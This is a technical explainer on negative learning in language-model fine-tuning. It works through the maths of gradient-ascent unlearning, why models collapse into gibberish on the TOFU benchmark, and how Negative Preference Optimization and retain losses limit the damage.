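# What the collapse of gradient-ascent unlearning teaches about penalizing unsafe behaviour

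## How training lowers the probability of a response

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful actions. Much of this training uses examples of responses developers want and makes those responses more likely. Developers usually also have examples of responses they don't want, such as answers that gave away a dangerous recipe, or logs of an AI agent deleting files it should have left alone. Training can also make chosen responses less likely, which researchers call negative learning. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular training data from a model), preference training and reinforcement learning among the uses of negative learning.

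A developer with such records wants to make the harmful trajectories rare while keeping the model otherwise as capable as it was. A trajectory is everything a model produces in one attempt at a task, from a single answer to a long series of agent actions. The obvious method is to run ordinary training backwards on each negative example, meaning each response or trajectory that should become less likely. In unlearning, this soon made models produce gibberish, but it has worked well in some other settings. Much of the difference is visible in a single training step, which is simple enough to calculate by hand.

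### The prediction loss and its reversal

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives a tiny number. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that implementations therefore work with log probabilities, which turn the product into a sum (about −21 in this case). They also use the probability ratio, which is the current model's probability of a response divided by that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before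 training. For long responses, small changes in token probabilities can change this ratio a lot. If each of the 200 tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the ratio drops from 1 to about 0.01, although the model's choice at any one position has hardly changed.

Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, −log π(y | x), and so raises the probability of y. Reversing the sign makes the loss log π(y | x), and minimizing that lowers the probability of y. Unlearning researchers call this gradient ascent, because descending the reversed loss is the same as climbing the original one. The rationale, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give it in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is that training on a text lowered its loss, so raising the loss again should roughly undo the training.

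The prediction loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the model assigns y a probability of 1. The reversed loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the reversed loss also lacks a target, since it specifies a response to avoid but not what the model should produce instead.

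### One negative update

What the model produces instead follows from the softmax function, the last step in computing its probabilities. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses among a few complete responses and holds one freely adjustable score, or logit, for each. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Let option 1 be the negative example. Its log probability is z₁ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). The derivative of this with respect to z₁ is 1 − p₁, and with respect to any other logit zⱼ it is −pⱼ. A negative update, meaning a training step that lowers the probability of a negative example, moves every logit against its derivative. With step size η:

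z₁ changes by −η(1 − p₁)

zⱼ changes by +η pⱼ, for every other option j

The penalized option's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. With a step size of 1, a model that starts out favouring a harmful answer changes like this:

| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
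| Harmful answer (penalized) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 |
| Second harmful answer | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.09 |
| Gibberish | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.02 |

This is a good result because nearly all the lost probability has gone to the refusal and the combined probability of the two harmful answers has dropped from 0.68 to 0.53.

If the two starting values are swapped, so that the second harmful answer has 0.30 and the refusal 0.08, the same update on the same negative example raises them to 0.44 and 0.09. The combined probability of harmful answers falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The formula does not distinguish a refusal from another harmful answer, and probability goes to whatever was already likely. Penalizing one harmful answer in a model that seldom refuses therefore mostly makes a different harmful answer more likely.

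Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses the same step for a model that trains only its final layer, and calls the result the squeezing effect. The penalized option always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the remaining options always becomes more likely. Among the rest, options that were already likely tend to gain probability, and unlikely ones tend to lose it. This happens because enlarging the softmax denominator indirectly shrinks the penalized option's share, and raising the highest logit enlarges the denominator most.

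### A push that does not fade

The factor 1 − p₁ is 0.4 when the harmful answer has probability 0.60, and 0.999 when it has probability 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes harder on a response the model almost never produces than on one it produces most of the time.

The side effects also get worse. Suppose a model already gives the harmful answer a probability of only 0.001, with a flat refusal at 0.70, a safe and useful answer at 0.25, and everything else at 0.049. One more update of the same size lowers the harmful answer to 0.0002, which has no practical value. It also raises the refusal to 0.79 and cuts the safe, useful answer to 0.18, even though that answer wasn't penalized. Ren finds that, in general, the less likely the penalized option is, the more severely the update shifts probability from the other options to the most likely one. Ten further steps would take the harmful answer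 below one in ten billion, and the logits would still be changing as fast as before.

Zhang and colleagues identify this constant push as a main reason for the collapse they observed in unlearning. Reinforcement learning has a related imbalance. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows that the size of the gradient a single token sends back through the network has upper and lower bounds proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Unlikely tokens therefore produce the largest updates, and one of the paper's two remedies is to give them less weight.

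So far the damage stays within one prompt, because each option had a logit of its own. A real network computes the logits for every prompt from the same parameters, so a change made for one prompt x alters the output for another prompt x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal (the rejection of harmless requests), uses a formula from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland to describe the change. For small steps:

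Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x, which for a negative update is the push just derived. K measures how much the parameters that set the logits for x also set those for x′. A converts the resulting logit changes at x′ into changes in log probability. If K is zero, the update does not affect x′. If x′ resembles x, it receives much of the push, including the squeezing. Harmless requests that read like harmful ones are therefore the most exposed, and developers least want a model to get worse on these requests.

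The softmax calculation reliably shows which way an update pushes the model at a given step, but Wang and colleagues warn against extending it to a whole training run, in which negative updates interact with positive ones. At checkpoints during preference training, they measured whether each kind of update moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On prompts from outside the training data, the negative updates at first moved the model away from those answers and only later towards them.

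### Who wrote the negative examples

How often a negative example appears in training matters as much as how strongly each update penalizes it. In on-policy training, the model learns from responses it has just generated. In off-policy training, the responses come from an older version of the model, another model or a fixed dataset, such as a developer's archive of past incidents.

On-policy training pushes only weakly against a bad response that has become rare, because the model must produce the response before training can penalize it. The average push on the response's logit is p(1 − p), which is its frequency, p, times the push per occurrence, 1 − p. This is 0.24 when p is 0.60 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Training on an archive doesn't weaken in this way, because the same record returns on every pass through the data, however unlikely the response has become.

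*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of the on-policy case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 7,500 problems with penalties for wrong answers and no rewards for right ones. Accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7% on a single attempt. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%, whereas training only on correct answers cut it to 91.2%. The paper derives the same redistribution as Ren but counts it as a benefit, because in its setting the other likely options included correct solutions. It recommends the approach for models with strong prior knowledge. Negative updates are evidently not destructive in themselves, though this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check every answer as the model produces it.

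### Three common training rules

REINFORCE, the simplest of the reinforcement learning methods, samples a response, obtains a reward (a number scoring the response) and subtracts a baseline such as the average reward in the batch. The difference is the advantage, A. The parameters θ then change by

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the response's log probability. A positive advantage gives ordinary training, scaled by A. A negative advantage gives a negative update.

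Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, takes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times, and safe answers earn 1 while harmful ones earn 0. If two answers are harmful, each gets an advantage of −1.73 and each safe answer gets +0.58. If only one is harmful, its advantage is −2.65, so the penalty per harmful answer grows as harmful answers become rarer. If none are harmful, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert notes that methods of this family are derived as on-policy but usually run slightly off-policy, because developers take several gradient steps on one batch or let the machines that generate responses lag behind those that train the model.

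Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for a fixed set of pairs, each holding a preferred and a rejected response to one prompt. Write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the probability ratios of the two responses against the reference model. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log ρ⁺ − β log ρ⁻)

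where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive setting, often 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can improve while the preferred response itself becomes less likely, an outcome known as likelihood displacement.

In the softmax example, pairing the negative update on the harmful answer with an equally strong positive update on the refusal counters squeezing, because the terms that redistribute probability cancel. The refusal's logit rises by 1, the harmful answer's falls by 1, and no other logit changes. From the starting values in the table, the refusal's probability rises to 0.72 and the harmful answer's falls to 0.19. But the cancellation requires both responses to share the same context, which Ren observes is fully true only at the first token. Once the two texts diverge, their later tokens are chosen in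 different contexts, and squeezing can build up along the sequence.

### The update weight

All of these rules apply the same basic gradient to a negative example and differ in how strongly they apply it. The update weight w is the factor by which a loss multiplies that gradient:

Δθ = −η · w · ∇ log π(y | x)

Gradient ascent has a weight of 1 throughout training. REINFORCE, applied to a stored response with a fixed negative advantage, has a weight equal to the size of that advantage, however rare the response becomes. In DPO the weight is β · σ(β log ρ⁻ − β log ρ⁺), which shrinks as training lowers the rejected response's probability relative to the preferred one's. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate, which is early evidence that the shrinking weight matters.

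The following sections compare penalties at the same four probability ratios: 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001. A ratio of 1 means training has not yet changed the response's probability, and a ratio of 0.0001 means the response is ten thousand times less likely than at the start. Gradient ascent has an update weight of 1 at all four ratios.

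## Gradient ascent on invented authors: how the model collapses

A constant update weight does most of its damage over a long training run, and the clearest records of such runs come from machine unlearning. A company might want to remove one person's data from a model because of a privacy law, or a novel because of copyright. The forget set is the data it wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the model's performance should stay the same.

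The ideal outcome is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large language model for every request costs too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model to behave like the retrained one. When asked about forgotten material, the retrained model would usually give a fluent wrong answer rather than refuse or produce gibberish. Language models often do this when asked about people missing from their training data. A safety developer has an easier target, because refusing a dangerous request is fine, but a collapse in the model's other abilities would be just as damaging.

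Gradient ascent looked like a natural shortcut, because the existing model and the retrained one differ only in the forget set's contribution.

### The TOFU benchmark

To judge an unlearned model, researchers need to compare it with a model retrained without the forgotten data, which they rarely have for real data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on these 4,000 pairs. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the pairs and another on the retain set alone, which takes little compute at this scale. They then try to make the first copy behave like the second. The three standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

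Forget quality measures how closely the two copies match. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark has a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers on the same template. The truth ratio is

R = (average probability of the five wrong answers) / (probability of the reworded correct answer)

where each probability is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't count as unlikely merely for being long. A model that has learned about the author should give a low ratio. A model that never saw the author has less reason to favour the correct answer, so its ratio should be higher. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for differences between two distributions, then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, and Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A low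 value can mean that the model still knows the answers. It can also mean that training has pushed the correct answers far below the level they have in the retrained model.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from three metrics each measured on retained authors, real authors and general world knowledge. The metrics are the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio and ROUGE-L recall (the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer). A harmonic mean falls almost to zero if any one score does, so a utility of zero doesn't prove that the model has lost every ability.

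Later work found weaknesses in these measures. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) warns that TOFU reuses training questions in its evaluations, which may inflate scores. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods improved greatly on forget quality, yet the unlearned models assigned much lower probability to a retrained model's actual answers than other retrained models did. TOFU is still in use, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) made it the primary benchmark for an audit of 398 unlearned models.

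### A peak at the sixth step

Maini and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they tried unlearned effectively. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied how gradient ascent failed during training. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 Meta model, for ten passes over the forget set, with 32 question-answer pairs per step.

When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. By that step the model had processed at most 192 examples, or fewer than five passes over the 40 pairs. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality also rose at first, but it peaked below 0.05 and then fell to almost zero. The model never passed the test in these longer runs.

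Utility meanwhile dropped quickly to zero. The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution had moved from the original model's on general-knowledge questions. The divergence grew rapidly, and the model's answers turned into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues explain the brief improvement by saying that gradient ascent may at first bring the model closer to the retrained one, but then moves it past that point and further away.

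### Stopping early and training on retained data

Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied from case to case without a discernible pattern, so stopping at the peak is harder than it seems. On TOFU, researchers can find that moment afterwards because they have the retrained model. A company with real data usually doesn't, so it can't calculate forget quality and has to guess when to stop. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, note that published TOFU scores for gradient ascent already depend on stopping early and picking the best checkpoint.

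Another common remedy, called gradient difference, adds a retain loss, which is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Some researchers instead add a KL term, which penalizes departures from the original model's predictions on that set. Maini and colleagues found that a retain loss usually helps, but in Zhang and colleagues' runs it did not prevent the collapse. On the 1% task, forget quality still peaked at the sixth step and then fell.

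Experiments on other models have had mixed results. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated gradient difference on Llama 3 models of three sizes in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, but left plain ascent out of their main comparison as "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tested ascent with a KL term. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used plain ascent as a baseline for their own method in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*

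| Source | Model and share forgotten | Training | Model utility | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Phi-1.5B, 10% | Ascent alone | 0.00 | 0.52 before unlearning |
| Garg and colleagues | Phi-1.5B, 10% | Ascent and retain loss | 0.36 | 0.52 before unlearning |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, 10% | Ascent and retain loss | 0.315 | 0.12 to 0.38 for other methods |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 10% | Ascent and retain loss | 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.15 for other methods |
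| *Attention Smoothing* | Llama 3.1 8B, 5% | Ascent and KL term | 0.36 | 0.75 for the highest-scoring method |
| Huang and colleagues | Phi-1.5B | Ascent alone | 0.507 | 0.518 before unlearning |

The papers use different evaluation methods, so only comparisons within a row are safe. A retain loss kept the 3B model among the better performers but failed on the 8B model, whose answers about real authors and world facts barely overlapped with the correct ones. The two results for ascent alone on Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, look contradictory, but the higher one may have come from a run that stopped before the collapse. Forget quality in that run was only 0.021, so the model kept its abilities but didn't forget enough.

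Gradient ascent can work without collapsing the model. Garg and colleagues also reproduce earlier results on GPT-Neo-1.3B, where the aim was to stop the model from reciting passages of its training data. Ascent cut the extraction score from 67.6 to 1.9 and left reasoning accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.7 instead of 49.8. It did some damage to text prediction, raising perplexity (higher is worse) from 11.5 to 15.8.

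The softmax calculation suggests why a retain loss doesn't reliably prevent collapse. The loss has almost no gradient on text the model already predicts well, so it starts to counteract the ascent term only after performance has begun to fall. The ascent term stays at nearly full strength throughout. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that the two terms may balance at an arbitrarily low probability for the forgotten text unless the retain loss becomes strong enough to stop the fall.

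### Why the model keeps moving

The reversed loss has no lower bound, and its push doesn't fade. Zhang and colleagues prove what this implies for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a parameter and adds up the results to get a score. A sigmoid function then turns the score into the probability of one of two labels. After t steps of ascent with step size η on n forget examples, the theorem states that

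C₁ · ηt / √n ≤ distance from the starting parameters ≤ C₂ · ηt / √n

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The distance here measures how far the scores of the forget examples have moved. It grows in proportion to the number of steps and never levels off.

The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than parameters, that the inputs are linearly independent and of moderate length, and that the starting parameters aren't too large. The proof also relies heavily on the assumption that the forget inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. At each step, an example's score changes through its own gradient and the gradients of the other examples. Because the inputs are nearly at right angles, the other examples' combined effect is at most half of the example's own. The example's own effect never weakens, so each step moves every score by at least a fixed amount. Since the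 score is the logarithm of the odds, the odds of the forgotten label shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still uses ascent, but limits instability by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. The formula shows that halving η in the logistic model doubles the number of steps needed to drift the same distance, which gives developers more time to stop but doesn't prevent the drift.

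The theorem proves that the parameters diverge, but not that other abilities suffer, because it does not include the retain set. In this model, ascent changes the parameters only along the directions of the forget inputs, so a retained input orthogonal to all of them would keep its prediction however long the run lasted. The model can collapse only if the material it should forget overlaps with the material it should keep.

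Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the distinct pairs of adjacent words in TOFU's forgotten questions and answers also occur in the retained ones. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes the failure of ascent to this kind of statistical dependence. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should perform on it about as well as on any unseen test data. Pushing performance on the forget set below that level will then hurt test performance too. The paper also shows that, in logistic regression, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move a model steadily further from the retrained one. In *UNO* (2025), an image generator no longer drew the digit 1 after 49 steps of ascent, but it had lost all the other digits as well.

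### Growing logits and weights

Garg and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with several layers. Let m be the largest amount by which any wrong token's logit exceeds the correct token's. With C tokens in the vocabulary, the prediction loss L satisfies

m ≤ L ≤ log(1 + C · exp(m))

The loss can therefore grow without limit only if the gap between logits does too. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a loss of 100 on a single token requires a gap of at least 88.

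The final layer computes the logits by multiplying its input activations by a weight matrix. If the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations grow instead, the gradient of these weights becomes arbitrarily large, because it is the product of the activations and an error signal that doesn't fade under ascent.

A further theorem extends the growth to earlier layers, since backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the final layer's weights. This result is weaker because its proof requires the layers in between to transmit at least some fixed fraction of the signal, but the stated assumption is only that they transmit some of it at each step. That fraction could shrink towards zero and cancel the growth.

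Garg and colleagues observed this growth when they trained Phi-1.5B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. Even with a retain loss, gradient norms reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps. The researchers then passed the adapter's weights through a sine function, which limits their size, without changing the ascent loss. Gradient norms stayed between roughly 10 and 100, utility held at 0.52 and forget quality reached 0.94. Limiting the weights with a different function, tanh, gave a utility of 0.49 and a forget quality of 0.34. These results are good evidence that runaway weights help cause the collapse. The paper's results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model are harder to rely on, because forget quality is 0.42 to 0.48 in its table but 0.85 to 0.92 in its text.

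Yin and colleagues recorded an ascent run step by step on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The prediction loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. If this is a per-token average, as such figures usually are, the model did much worse than random guessing, which would score about 12. A loss that high means the model had become extremely confident in wrong tokens, as the analysis of growing logits predicts. The run started from a model that had already undergone unlearning with another method, so it doesn't exactly repeat the 2024 experiments.

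The same paper measures how far ascent overshoots. At the most uncertain position in each answer, it compares the probability of the correct token with its strongest competitor's. In the retrained model, the correct token was about 55 times less likely than the competitor, on a geometric average. After ascent, it was about 10³² times less likely, and utility was 0.000. The paper tested this on only one starting model.

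### Whether ascent undoes learning

These results suggest that gradient ascent does not reverse training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that ascent on the forget set is not the inverse of the original training, which shaped the same parameters with both the forget and retain sets. Even if ascent did retrace the model's path exactly, nothing in the loss would stop it at the starting point. Ascent pushes the probability of the forgotten answers below what it was before the model was trained on them, and continues to lower it.

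Huang and colleagues asked whether unlearning needs ascent. They first compared ascent on the forget set with further ordinary training on it, using a retain loss in both cases. At every weighting they tried, ascent reduced utility more and moved the model further from the original. However, the comparison was biased towards ordinary training, because the model could already recite the forget set almost perfectly and had little left to learn from it.

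Their alternative is more informative. They train the model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL term to preserve its predictions on the retain set. They then take the resulting change in the parameters and apply it in the opposite direction:

θ(forget) = θ(original) + α · (θ(original) − θ(memorized))

With α at 4, Llama-2-7B reached a forget quality of 0.063 and a utility of 0.650, compared with 0.014 and 0.633 for gradient ascent. The improvement is modest, since three other methods in the same comparison reached 0.054. Doubling α to 8 reduced forget quality to 0.032.

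For a single small step, this method is the same as gradient ascent. If memorizing changes the parameters by −η∇L, where L is the prediction loss on the forget set, then reversing that change and multiplying it by α gives +αη∇L, an ascent step. The KL term makes no difference here because its gradient is zero at the starting point. The methods diverge over longer runs. Memorization slows as the model approaches perfect recall, which limits the change available to reverse, and α then determines how far the model moves. Under ascent, the distance depends on when the developer stops training. The lack of a limit on that distance therefore seems to be a bigger problem than ascent's initial direction.

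## Negative preference optimization and other bounded forgetting losses

The paper by Zhang and colleagues that documented the collapse of gradient ascent also proposed a replacement, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), whose updates shrink as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. They derived NPO from DPO, whose update weight also shrinks. DPO needs a preferred response to pair with each rejected one, but a forget set contains only rejected responses.

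### Removing the preferred response from DPO

NPO drops the preferred response's ratio, ρ⁺, from the DPO loss, −log σ(β log ρ⁺ − β log ρ⁻). Writing r for the rejected response's ratio, which remains, this gives

−log σ(−β log r) = log(1 + r^β)

Zhang and colleagues multiply the result by 2/β, so the NPO loss is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1, and the loss is (2/β) log 2, which is about 1.4 for β = 1 and 13.9 for β = 0.1. As r falls towards zero, the loss approaches zero but never goes below it, so making the text less likely can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. The 1 inside the logarithm creates this limit. Without it the loss would be 2 log r, which has no lower bound, like the gradient-ascent loss.

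Differentiating the loss gives the basic gradient of log π(y | x) multiplied by the update weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

One can therefore implement NPO as gradient ascent with a weight recomputed at each step and treated as a constant. Wang and colleagues show that this version has exactly the same gradient, although its loss values differ.

The weight is 1 at the start, and β sets how quickly it falls. If β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed ratio, the weight stays at 1, and NPO turns into gradient ascent. At the four standard ratios the weights are:

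| Probability ratio | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |

The choice of β strongly affects side effects. In the earlier softmax example, a model gave a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and a safe, useful answer 0.25, and one more step of gradient ascent cut the useful answer to 0.18. Suppose the harmful answer had a probability of 0.60 before training, so that its ratio is now about 0.0017. An NPO step of the same size with β = 0.1 cuts the useful answer to 0.20, only slightly better than gradient ascent, while a step with β = 1 leaves it at 0.25.

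*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models by using gradients to estimate how each unlearning step affects performance on forgotten and retained data. NPO removed knowledge less effectively than gradient ascent but did less harm to performance on retained data. At β = 1 or 2, this harm was smaller than the intended effect on forgotten data.

### The effect of response length

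The ratio r covers a whole response. Yin and colleagues confirm that NPO applies the sigmoid to the log ratio summed over the entire sequence, both as published and in their own code.

Suppose every token in a 200-token answer falls from a probability of 0.90 to 0.55. The ratio for the answer is then about e⁻⁹⁸. Even with β = 0.1, the update weight is only about 0.0001, so training on this answer has almost stopped. But each token is still more likely than all its alternatives combined, and a model that always picks the most likely token would reproduce the answer word for word. In a five-token answer, the same fall per token gives a ratio of about 0.09 and a weight of 0.88, so training continues at nearly full strength.

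A β that works for short answers can therefore leave long ones largely intact. The problem would be worse for agent trajectories, which can be many thousands of tokens long.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) proposes SimNPO, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens and needs no reference model. To isolate the effect of length, the paper takes β to zero, which removes the fading and leaves gradient ascent with a retain loss. Dividing each response's gradient by its length still improved forget quality significantly. The paper also reports that NPO's weights stay mostly near 1 during the first pass over the data. NPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent during that pass and can already damage the model.

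### Slower drift without an end point

Zhang and colleagues extended their theorem on logistic regression to NPO. The assumptions are the same as for gradient ascent, except that the step size η must also be at most 1. After t steps on n forget examples, the distance from the starting parameters lies between two curves of the form

C₁ · √n · log(1 + C · ηt / n)

with a smaller constant C for the lower curve than for the upper one. Under gradient ascent the distance grows in proportion to t. Under NPO it grows with the logarithm of t, which the paper describes as exponentially slower.

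The proof follows the score of a single forget example. As the score moves, r falls exponentially, and the next step shrinks with r^β. If the first step has size c, the distance b that the score has moved is roughly

b(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + βct)

With β = 0.1 and c = 1, the score moves about 7 units in 10 steps, 46 in 1,000 and 92 in 100,000. At a constant rate, it would move 10, 1,000 and 100,000 units. The two methods move the score at similar rates at first, then diverge as the weight falls.

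The logarithm has no upper limit, so NPO slows the drift but does not end it. The loss has a lower bound of zero, but no finite parameter values reach it, and every step still lowers the loss slightly. Zhang and colleagues regard some divergence as necessary and perhaps unavoidable in unlearning. In practice, a developer who stops somewhat late does much less damage with NPO than with gradient ascent.

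Limiting the size of each gradient would not achieve this. Yin and colleagues note that the gradient with respect to a token's logits never exceeds √2 in length, even under gradient ascent.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments on TOFU used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If forgetting is the only objective, this division should partly cancel the effect of a shrinking update weight. If a retain loss is added, however, the forgetting gradient shrinks relative to the retention gradient, and the optimizer preserves that difference.

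A small classification experiment in the same paper fits this account. The researchers trained for 2,000 steps with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. Under gradient ascent, predictions on the retained data kept moving away from the retrained model's, even with a retain loss. Under NPO with a retain loss, the gap grew slowly and then levelled off.

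### Results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of NPO (alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL term) in the same TOFU setup in which gradient ascent had collapsed. On the 1% task, all three reached nearly perfect forget quality. On the 5% task, only the NPO versions passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. On the 10% task, every method outside the NPO family stayed below that threshold, and only NPO with a retain loss achieved meaningful forget quality while preserving utility well.

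These comparisons use the epoch at which each method had its highest forget quality, which favours unstable methods. NPO benefited less from this choice because its forget quality levelled off after several epochs and stayed there. The NPO models' divergence from the original model on forgotten questions also settled at a moderate level, whereas it grew sharply under gradient ascent.

NPO with a retain loss also gave better answers. It produced fluent but incorrect sentences about forgotten authors, often using the same template as the original answer, and still answered other questions correctly. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" to forgotten questions tended to give the same reply to common-sense questions.

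The retain loss contributed a good deal to these results. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that practical unlearning methods typically add a retain loss to their forgetting loss. On the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues varied the retain loss coefficient from 0 to 5 while keeping the NPO coefficient fixed. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Forget quality also rose as the coefficient went from 0 to 2, which surprised the researchers, and then fell between 2 and 5.

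They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while NPO removes particular facts. The combination brings the model closer to a retrained one, which raises forget quality. Beyond a certain point, the retain loss probably outweighs NPO and leaves too many facts in place.

When the researchers enlarged the forget set to 20% and 30% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method whose forget quality exceeded 0.05. At 50%, its forget quality reached only about 0.001 with the standard retain loss coefficient. With the coefficient raised to 5 for the 50% task and 12 for the 90% task, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55 in both.

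These runs show that a model can avoid collapse under a very large amount of negative training if it also gets enough ordinary training. They are weaker evidence that NPO is better than other losses, since the researchers tuned the coefficients only for NPO. The forget quality scores also cover only the questions in the standard 10% task, because the test requires reworded answers, which did not exist for the other questions.

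### Damage that remains under NPO

In later experiments, models often still lost some of their abilities after NPO. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) tested NPO on four models. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) repeated the test on the smallest of them with five random seeds. Garg and colleagues list an NPO result for Phi-1.5B from earlier work. All the figures below are for the 10% task.

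| Source | Model | Utility after NPO | Utility of retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Phi-1.5B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.591 |
| Entesari and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| Entesari and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.514 | 0.645 |
| Entesari and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 0.543 | 0.642 |
| Entesari and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.652 | 0.649 |

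None of these models collapsed completely, but only the 8B model kept all its utility. Entesari and colleagues gave the two losses equal coefficients in every NPO run and did little tuning, so a larger coefficient for the retain loss might have prevented some of the damage.

Without a retain loss, the decline can be much steeper. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran NPO on the 5% task for ten epochs, or about 60 steps. Utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

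NPO has also struggled on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. MUSE also tests knowledge the model should keep, scoring its answers from 0 to 100 against correct ones. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), NPO reduced this score from 69.1 to 23.7 on the books and from 55.5 to 46.5 on the news. Zhou and colleagues recorded scores of 10.6 on the books and 42.4 on the news with a retain loss, and zero on both without one.

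Toufikuzzaman and colleagues obtained a much better retention score on the books, 57.4, but partly because their model had forgotten less. It scored 34.2 for reproducing the books word for word, compared with 14.5 for a retrained model and zero in the other two studies.

### Penalizing fewer tokens

Zhou and colleagues suspected that NPO causes damage because it penalizes every token of an answer being unlearned. In a sentence about an author's birthplace, for example, only the city's name is private, and the rest are ordinary words that the model needs elsewhere. The researchers used ChatGPT to separate the unwanted words from the general ones. For long texts, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each word from its context, and treated correctly predicted words as general.

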